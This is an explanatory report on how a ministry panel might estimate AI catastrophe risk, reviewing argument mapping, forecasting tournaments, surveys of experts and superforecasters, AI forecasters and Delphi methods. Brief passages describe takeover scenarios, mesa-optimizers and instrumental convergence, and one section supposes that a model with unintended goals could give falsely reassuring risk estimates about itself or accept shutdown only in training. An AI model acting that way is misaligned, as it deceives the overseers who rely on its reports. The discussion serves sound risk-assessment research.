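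Practice is another problem, because students do better the second time they sit the same kind of test, and the two versions of the California test share some identical or nearly identical questions. Twardy replied that practice can't explain why mapping classes gained more than other classes that also sat the test twice. That is a fair reply, but the results still depend heavily on the choice of test. Cullen and colleagues pointed to other recent studies in which students took both tests and the effects were three times smaller on the LSAT questions than on the California test.

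Cullen and colleagues' own seminar raised LSAT scores. Its students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the controls answered about 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues put this advantage at 0.71 standard deviations, but they divided it by the spread of the students' *gains*. Dividing by the spread of first-test scores, which is closer to usual practice in this research, gives about 0.5. Adjusting for the seminar students' slightly lower starting scores reduces the advantage to about 0.4. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar marked 15 of their essays and 44 by students from a lecture course. The seminar essays were better by 0.87 standard deviations, with the largest difference in how well the students understood the arguments.

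The seminar students may have improved because of intensive practice and feedback rather than the diagrams. They were supposed to analyse arguments for at least ten hours a week, with three instructors in the room and written comments on every assignment, while the controls had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate these effects, and had begun laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with prose explanations. Twardy thought that the maps mattered most, because a student working in prose can avoid deciding how an argument fits together, but accepted that this might be wrong.

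*Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument mapping software in higher education, described the evidence as promising but limited. It classed 34 of the studies as quasi-experiments, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured success in so many ways, from standard tests to course grades, that they are hard to compare.

These studies suggest that a semester of intensive argument mapping improves people's analysis of arguments by between a third and three-quarters of a standard deviation, with the diagrams contributing an unknown part of that gain. The ministry's panel will not have a semester, but it could recruit people who already have the training or have a trained person draw the map while the others argue. The studies tested neither arrangement.

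### Does a shared map help a group discuss?

Only 14 of the 45 studies in the 2025 review had students work solely in groups. The best evidence on group discussion comes instead from the Deliberatorium, a website built by Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on which people construct a single map together. Users add issues, proposals for resolving them, and arguments for and against each proposal, rather than posting comments in chronological order.

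In *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta compared the Deliberatorium with an ordinary web forum. More than 400 members of Italy's Democratic Party used one or the other to debate how to reform the electoral law. This was apparently the first systematic comparison of its kind at that scale.

The results were mixed. *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Calabretta, 2018) reported that the forum produced more activity and ideas than the Deliberatorium, and that its users thought they had collaborated better. The Deliberatorium's users made fewer self-referential arguments and spent more effort viewing and rating others' posts. *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020) reported that many of the forum's ideas were redundant and that a few speakers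 were highly central to the discussion. The Deliberatorium's map had more arguments for each idea and more contact between separate clusters of users.

Klein, who designed the Deliberatorium, gives a more favorable account of the map in a later case study with Spada and Paulson, apparently of the same experiment. The case study acknowledges that users found the tool less intuitive, but reports that they stayed about as engaged as the forum's users, interacted more and were more respectful. The two accounts may just count activity differently, but reading only one could leave the wrong impression. Klein and Majdoubi (2024) later compared structured and unstructured online discussions in *The medium is the message* and found half as many highly toxic posts in the structured ones.

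Reducing repetition and toxicity matters less for a panel of twelve civil servants than for a crowd, because the panel is less prone to either. But it would help the ministry if members read one another's arguments more closely and the talkative ones had less influence. These comparisons did not address whether a map also brings out information that only one member has, such as what the engineer knows about the faulty monitoring system. They also could not show whether the better discussion led to a better answer, since there is no correct electoral law to check it against.

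### Does a map make a group's probabilities more accurate?

There is very little evidence on this question. The closest work, *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), describes a method that ties each group member's forecast to their view of the arguments.

One member proposes a probability and gives a reason. The paper's example is a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics would not go ahead as planned, because a poll showed that 80% of the Japanese public wanted them cancelled. Other members add arguments for raising or lowering the number, such as that the poll came from an unreliable source. They can then support or attack those arguments, for instance by pointing out that the pollster had often been wrong about Japanese affairs. Everyone votes on these supporting and attacking claims, and software uses each person's votes to give every argument for raising or lowering a strength between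 0 and 1. It then works out a score for that person:

Score = average strength of arguments for raising − average strength of arguments for lowering

A member with a negative score may not raise the forecast, and a member with a positive score may not lower it. The size of the score also limits how far the member can move:

|new forecast − proposed forecast| ÷ proposed forecast ≤ |score|

Someone with a score of −0.5 can therefore lower the 75% to 37.5% but no further. If they try to go lower, the software blocks the forecast until they change it, change their votes or add a new argument. Once all the forecasts are within their limits, the software averages them, giving more weight to people with better past Brier scores. The average can be the starting proposal for another round.

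This procedure is attractive for a panel on AI risk because a member whose estimate doesn't match their stated reasons has to say what else they are considering. After a first test, the researchers concluded that the method had the potential to make forecasts more accurate, but they didn't show that it does.

The limit on movement would also work badly for small probabilities. If the senior official proposes 1% for loss of control, nobody can go above 2% in that round, however strong they think the arguments are, because the score can never exceed 1. A panel whose members all believed the probability was 20% would need at least five rounds to reach that figure, but a panel could drop from 1% to zero in one round. The ministry could avoid this by limiting changes in the odds instead of the probability. It would still have no long-run Brier scores to weight its members by.

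No published experiment seems to have compared the accuracy of probabilities on AI questions between panels given an argument map and panels without one. The experiments on splitting an estimate into parts are indirect support at best, because the groups in them didn't draw anything. A map could even reduce accuracy if members mistook a tidy diagram for a complete one and became overconfident.

### Maps of the AI risk debate

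A panel can start from an existing map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large map of the debate over catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The project's members built it from a literature review and discussions with experts, extending an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. An arrow on this map means that the answer to one question should change the estimate for the next, not that one claim supports another. For example, if advanced AI will act as an agent, it is more likely to try to improve itself, which makes a sudden jump in capability more likely. The software can take probabilities, so the map is related to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that carry probabilities.

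The main disputes on the map are these:

- whether analogies, such as the one with human evolution, say much about AI
- which technologies could lead to machines with high-level intelligence
- whether capability will grow steadily or jump, perhaps because systems improve themselves
- whether high-level intelligence could be spread across many systems that do not act as agents
- whether training will produce "mesa-optimizers", models that pursue goals of their own which may differ from what their developers intended
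- how much safety research would help
- how a failure or takeover would unfold

The list helps check whether a panel has forgotten something, but it doesn't show which disputes divide people most. Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to measure that in *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026). They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers. Two models worked on each step separately, and a third reconciled their answers. The models sorted the arguments' premises into types, then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one to find where they conflicted. They counted a conflict as a root disagreement if settling it would also settle others.

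| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation, as a spam filter blocks junk mail | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | People will have assistants at least as clever as the AI systems trying to manipulate them | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | There is no second chance after an existential catastrophe | 38.6% | 19.0% |
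| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. So the optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about present facts or what would be good. Koçak and colleagues summed up the split as design against emergence. Optimists tended to see AI as an artefact without the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists saw it as a process whose results its makers can't fully foresee or control.

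Their comparison of two guests illustrates this. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies and that AI will develop gradually enough for them to do so again. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, likened permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies when the first failure may leave no chance to try again.

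A study of transcripts would miss values that people leave unsaid, so Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises. They found that 42.5% of the value premises and 39.7% of the definitions were unstated, but only about 5% of the forecasts. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. However, a model that fills in a missing value may well choose an uncontroversial one, and the study would then find agreement where there is none.

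Podcast guests are also an odd sample, and a panel that includes economists and officials may disagree about other things. Even so, the ministry could use these results to plan its mapping. Panel members will probably state their forecasts without prompting, so whoever draws the map should ask about definitions and values. In the shutdown map, the panel should spend most of its discussion on 1c and 2b, the causal claims about what agents do and whether the effects of training last. LeCun and Yampolskiy would probably agree on almost everything else in that branch.

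## Choosing the panel: experts, forecasters, the public or AI models

On AI risk, the choice of panel members can determine a group's answer before it deliberates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. If the ministry filled its twelve seats with seven people who held the worried view and five who held the sceptical one, the panel's median would be 20%. Replacing two of the worried members with sceptics would lower the median to 0.12%. All the worried participants in 2023 were experts in a relevant field and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so a ministry that chooses between experts and forecasters for their skills may unintentionally choose the panel's conclusion too.

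### The case for each kind of panelist

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains why its 2022 tournament included both experts and superforecasters. Experts know the subject, and superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though only over short periods.

Expertise in AI covers only part of the argument. The ministry's engineer knows how monitoring systems fail, which bears on whether safe systems are hard to build. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a trillion dollars of AI damage grows into permanent human disempowerment, depends as much on armies, markets and governments as on AI, and an engineer has no special knowledge of those. The ministry should therefore identify the experts on each premise. It will probably need someone who has managed a national emergency as well as someone who builds AI. Superforecasters are most useful where nobody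 is an expert, because they have practice in estimating probabilities from limited evidence.

One reason to include the public is that parts of the argument depend on what ordinary people would do or accept, which specialists can misjudge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The public is also as entitled as anyone to judge whether a future run by machines would be worth having. But in the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on accuracy, which the Forecasting Research Institute compared to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. The ministry could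 ask a larger public sample what people would do, accept or value, and leave most of the probabilities to others.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The tournament is the best direct comparison of experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had known answers by then, which covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

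Both groups did badly on AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
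| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were only slightly less wrong. On the olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The four results are also weaker evidence for the experts than four independent successes would be, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

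Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

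The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change formula, though the evidence was weak, and it did not beat the trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For a catastrophe without precedent, the no-change formula gives zero every year and is right until the catastrophe happens, so it can't be used to judge the risk of loss of control. A trend line is more useful for Carlsmith's first premise, about what AI will be able to do, and the ministry could keep one next to the panel's estimates.

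Short-run accuracy had near-zero correlations with beliefs about the various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. This shows only that equally accurate people hold very different views on long-run questions, not that skill is irrelevant to them. Only some of the 38 resolved questions concerned AI. More will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

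### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress even after seeing how fast AI could improve. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Almost the only people who overestimated it were the leaders of AI companies, and they did so slightly. Todd included his own forecasts, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

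| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
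| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd traced his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misread test scores. On the curve that progress was following, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

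Todd scored the forecasts informally, mostly by comparing central forecasts with outcomes instead of calculating something like a Brier score, and several of his examples reflect the same trend. But the errors are large and nearly all in the same direction. The main exception is the wider economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

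Todd made his formal forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The results below come from two waves in spring 2026 and are medians, except in the last row. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the April and May wave, and a later institute post covers the May and June wave.

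| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

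On the first three questions, experts and superforecasters are now closer to each other than to the public. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters' forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as experts' did. A ministry that recruits superforecasters today should not assume that they hold the views superforecasters held in 2022.

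Some of these forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. On May 8, with more than seven months of 2026 left, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP asked experts to forecast when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. An expert's forecast of the panel's opinion may differ from what that expert believes about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had to revise its report of an earlier question with this kind of framing, after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem.

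### Do these errors discredit a group's risk estimates?

People who distrust the estimates can point out that they depend on how fast the panel expects AI to progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A panel that wrongly expects slow progress will therefore underestimate the overall risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, a panel that gave slow progress an 80% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%, while one that gave it a 20% chance would put it at 8.4%.

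Forecasters have also underestimated dangerous capabilities, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk than mathematics scores are. Epoch AI reported that the 421 forecasters gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

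The best reply is that most of the disagreement about risk concerns things other than AI progress. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument arrived at a low total probability because they gave low probabilities to the later premises, about damage and recovery, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about those. Raising their 80% for the first premise to 100% would increase the product of their six answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Forecasters' views about the pace of progress also have not predicted their accuracy. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

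How much less to trust forecasters depends on why they were wrong. If they only misjudged the speed of AI progress, a panel can correct for that and keep its other estimates. If they have a general habit of expecting too little change, their estimates for the later premises are suspect too. They might underestimate the damage from AI, which would make their risk estimate too low, or underestimate how quickly governments would respond, which would make it too high. However, the same people expected too much change in their climate forecasts, which is evidence against a general habit.

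To guard against the simpler error, misjudging the speed of AI progress, the ministry can ask the panel for separate risk estimates under slow and rapid progress, as LEAP did. It can then weight the two estimates by the latest evidence on speed. This doesn't correct any errors in the estimates themselves.

### Concern about AI: cause or effect of working on it

AI safety researchers are usually worried about AI, and it isn't obvious how much weight their worry deserves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Respondents clustered around two views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it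 is an agent they may not be able to control.

The least worried people knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field wrote that this knowledge gap appears to influence how people assess the risk.

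The influence could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary than people who find the whole idea implausible. Colleagues and grants may then keep a safety researcher's concern high, just as a salary from an AI company may keep an engineer's concern low. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Field's sample also included only about ten safety researchers, the group that matters most here, and most of them were recruited through one fellowship. Field emailed 1,090 people, and the 10% who replied may well have been more interested in AI safety than those who didn't.

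The ministry could ask candidates what they thought before they entered the field and what changed their minds. An engineer who took a safety job for the technical problems and became worried after seeing test results has evidence the panel can examine. If someone took the job because an argument had already convinced them, the panel can examine the argument, but that person's years in the field don't make it stronger. People's memories of their old opinions are unreliable, so estimates they wrote down at the time would be better still.

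Self-selected, worried people have not been bad forecasters of AI progress. Most of the 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis came through social media and a newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion, so concern had not led them to exaggerate AI's commercial success. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, has also held up fairly well. A follow-up from the same team, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), judged that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. This record is a reason not to exclude worried forecasters as alarmists,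 though it does not confirm their views about catastrophe.

A fair way to recruit panelists is to set eligibility by job or publications before looking at anyone's opinions. The ministry should also record how many people refuse and ask them for a quick estimate, to see whether their estimates differ from those of people who accept.

### Panel size and diversity

Adding people to a panel helps much less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many people with unrelated errors:

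n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 12 members are worth | 100 members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, expanding the ministry's panel from 12 to 100 people barely increases its effective size, while choosing 12 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 doubles it. Nobody can measure this correlation for a catastrophe that has not happened, but experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four AI tests in 2022, which suggests that it is high. After the first dozen members, the ministry would probably gain more from adding one person whose errors have different causes than from adding ten more AI engineers.

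Weak members can also make a large group worse than a small one. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below. This is a good reason to select members by past performance, but only on questions where a relevant record exists.

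A ministry that wants a range of views may invite equal numbers of people worried about AI risk and sceptics. This makes sense for a discussion, because each side has to answer the other's best arguments. But the panel's overall median would mostly reflect who was invited, so the ministry should report each side's median separately.

### AI models as panelists

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every leading model on the ForecastBench test. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system,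 from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The AI systems now answer different questions, and the institute admits that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, so the model may have been doing little more than copying them. The same suspicion applies to people, however. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none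 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price they were given.

The Metaculus competition avoids relying on an old baseline because its professionals compete again each season. They beat the team of the ten best programs by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, and Wilson found the latter difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every program.

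These tests are weaker evidence of how well models would judge an argument like Carlsmith's, whose premises are mostly conditional and concern AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told him that models were probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Alexander reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening that year, so adding models to the panel would not have corrected the error.

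Models could still do work that a human panel has no time for. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and a model can estimate the risk under each combination overnight. The ministry could also ask a model the same question with and without Carlsmith's 5% to see how much the published figure changes the answer, which it couldn't do with a person who had already seen the figure. A model with a search tool may find evidence on monitoring failures that otherwise only the engineer would have known about.

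The ministry should collect the models' estimates before showing them the panel's. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave two models the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17–28%, but averaging their original forecasts with the human ones worked better. The models were from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed.

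A panel of 12 AI models would provide fewer than 12 independent judgments. Schoenegger and colleagues combined 12 models into a crowd that matched 925 people on 31 questions, but several of the models were versions of one another, such as GPT-4 with and without web search. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

The text AI models are trained on includes the debate about AI risk, so a model that gives 5% for Carlsmith's argument may be repeating his estimate from memory. Forecasting researchers have a similar worry about testing models on questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests, because the answers can leak into them. The ministry could check for memorised views by rewording the premises, removing famous names and changing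 the evidence. If the estimate hardly moves when the evidence changes, the panel should ignore it.

The hardest problem is that the question is about the models themselves. Their developers train them in how to answer questions about AI safety and have a commercial interest in those answers. A model with goals its developers did not intend could also give reassuring estimates, for the same reason that it might accept shutdown only in training. Scores on ForecastBench and Metaculus can't rule this out, because a model can forecast elections and interest rates accurately and still give distorted answers about itself. The panel can reasonably use a model's estimate of how fast computing costs will fall, but it should exclude from the median the model's estimate of how likely AI systems are to seek power, and report it separately.

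## Delphi panels: anonymous estimates, feedback and revision

The ministry could average its panelists' private estimates. A Delphi panel adds a step where members see how the others answered and can then change their own answers. In experiments on factual questions, this brought the estimates closer together and, more often than not, made the group's answer slightly more accurate. Members of a panel on AI catastrophe can see their estimates converge, but they can't check whether the estimates have become more accurate.

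### The procedure, round by round

*Delphi*, a short guide to the method, traces it to RAND's attempts in the 1950s to forecast the damage from atomic bombs. Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer introduced the step of showing people a summary of the group's answers and asking them again. Dalkey thought the name misleading because the method had little to do with oracles. He guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned, many of them companies' forecasts of new technology.

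For the ministry's question, a panel would run roughly like this:

1. A facilitator sends everyone the same question, with a definition of the outcome and a date. Members reply privately with an estimate and usually a reason.
2. The facilitator removes the names, summarises the answers and sends everyone the summary.
3. Members answer again, and may keep their first estimate or change it. The facilitator may ask people with unusual estimates to explain them.
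4. After one or more repeats, the facilitator takes the median or mean of the final answers. Nobody has to agree with the result.

The organisers have to decide what feedback to give members between rounds. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists the options as individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. Dalkey's panels normally saw the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Graefe and Armstrong's panels saw every estimate, along with any comments. A median gives members an obvious number to move towards, so Dalkey suggested telling each member only where they ranked in the group, which would show them whether their answer was unusual without giving them a target.

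In Dalkey's experiment, students who saw one another's reasons were no more accurate, and improved no more, than a control group that answered three times without seeing any. Dalkey asked students whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers to explain it, and sent the group a summary of the reasons before the third round. But the students could offer one another only opinions, and Dalkey warned that hard information might work differently. The ministry's engineer has hard information about the faulty monitoring system, so the ministry should ask members to give their reasons and attach the test result or incident report behind them.

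The *Delphi* guide gives two to five questionnaires as usual for a panel of perhaps 15 to 25 people. More rounds are not necessarily better. In a small four-round experiment, Dalkey found that answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

Skulmoski (2007) mentions that organisers may stop when the panel reaches consensus, when new ideas stop appearing, or when members have exchanged enough information. Consensus is a poor stopping rule for AI risk. If the organisers keep going until people agree, the agreement is partly a product of the rule, and some members may agree because they are tired of the questionnaire. The ministry would do better to fix the number of rounds in advance.

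The facilitator can influence the panel's judgments through the way they summarise comments. If an engineer writes that a particular monitoring system fails under heavy load, and the facilitator shortens this to "technical concerns about oversight", the panel never learns about the specific problem. Sending members the original comments along with the summary is an easy precaution. The facilitator can also clarify the question between rounds. If the first round shows that half the panel took "escape human control" to include a brief outage, the second round should use a better definition, and the organisers should not count the resulting changes in estimates as changes of mind.

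Finally, panelists can give a range as well as a single number. Dalkey had 30 students give a low, a middle and a high estimate for each of twenty questions. After feedback, the group's median improved on ten questions and got worse on one. This was his best result, but the experiment had no control group. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a panel that estimated how much language models add to particular risks. The panel used a Delphi variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts give a best guess and a range around it to reduce overconfidence.

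### What convergence shows

Suppose five members of the ministry's panel estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, see one another's answers and estimate it again.

| Panelist | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 1% |
| C | 3% | 3% |
| D | 10% | 8% |
| E | 30% | 25% |
| **Median** | 3% | 3% |
| **Mean** | 8.9% | 7.6% |

The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest has fallen from 60 to 25. The median has not changed, because no member's estimate crossed it. Dalkey pointed out that if every member adopted the median, the panel would agree perfectly but its answer would be the same as before.

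The mean fell by 1.3 percentage points, mostly because E's estimate fell from 30% to 25%. A's estimate doubled, a larger proportional change than E's, but this added only 0.1 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the panel had become less worried.

D and E may have lowered their estimates because they learned of a safeguard from the others' reasons. Or they may have learned nothing, and moved because it is uncomfortable to be at 30% when the middle of the group is at 3%. Anonymity doesn't remove that discomfort, since E can see the gap even if nobody knows who E is. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi panels.

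The ministry could ask everyone who changes an estimate to say why. Fish (2020) did this in three Delphi surveys and categorized 2,298 reasons. The most common was having had time to reflect, followed by "vicarious thinking", which means taking other people's views into account. Each made up about a fifth of the reasons, and people attributed most of the vicarious thinking to seeing other participants' scores. Such a count probably understates conformity, because few people will admit that they wanted to fit in, but it would still show whether anyone had cited a specific fact.

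Panellists can also converge in the wrong direction. If E is the engineer and based the 30% on knowledge of the monitoring fault, the others should have moved towards E. Instead E moved towards them, so the panel's mean is now further from the best-informed estimate, and the narrower spread makes the panel look more certain.

### When revision improves the answer

Revision improves a panel's estimate if the people who know least change their answers most. Dalkey explained this by dividing a panel into *holdouts*, who keep their first estimate, and *swingers*, who change it. In the example, B and C are the holdouts, with a mean of 2%. A, D and E are the swingers, and their mean falls from 13.5% to 11.3%. The panel's mean therefore falls from 8.9% to 7.6%, closer to the holdouts' mean. If the holdouts were closer to the truth, the panel's mean has improved.

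Dalkey tested the Delphi method with paid university students in 1968. They answered questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. Across 220 questions, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Students who kept their original answers had been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them.

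Students in two experiments did not show this improvement when they answered the questions again without feedback. After a day, the group's median had improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. After half an hour, it had improved on four and worsened on seven. "Time to reflect", the most common reason in Fish's surveys, may therefore change people's answers without making them more accurate.

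Dalkey also found a weaker effect that his theory did not explain. Among people whose estimates were equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. He suggested that feedback brought out information the group had not used in the first round, but he could not say how.

In the first round, questions with a wide spread of answers tended to have large errors, so the spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. A panel that publishes only its final spread will therefore look too certain, so the ministry should publish the first-round spread too.

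In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) had much less success with forecasts. They gave 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person answered, saw 6 to 18 other people's answers with reasons, and could then revise their own answer. The researchers had collected the other people's answers beforehand and always showed two that disagreed with the participant for every one that agreed.

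Participants changed only about one answer in ten. Changes from wrong to right were roughly as common as changes from right to wrong, so accuracy did not improve overall. Unconfident people were no more likely to change their answers than confident people, which counts against the theory that the least informed change their answers most. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more answers, and they are not obviously the people who know least. On one question, many more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one, so persuasive reasons can also make a group less accurate.

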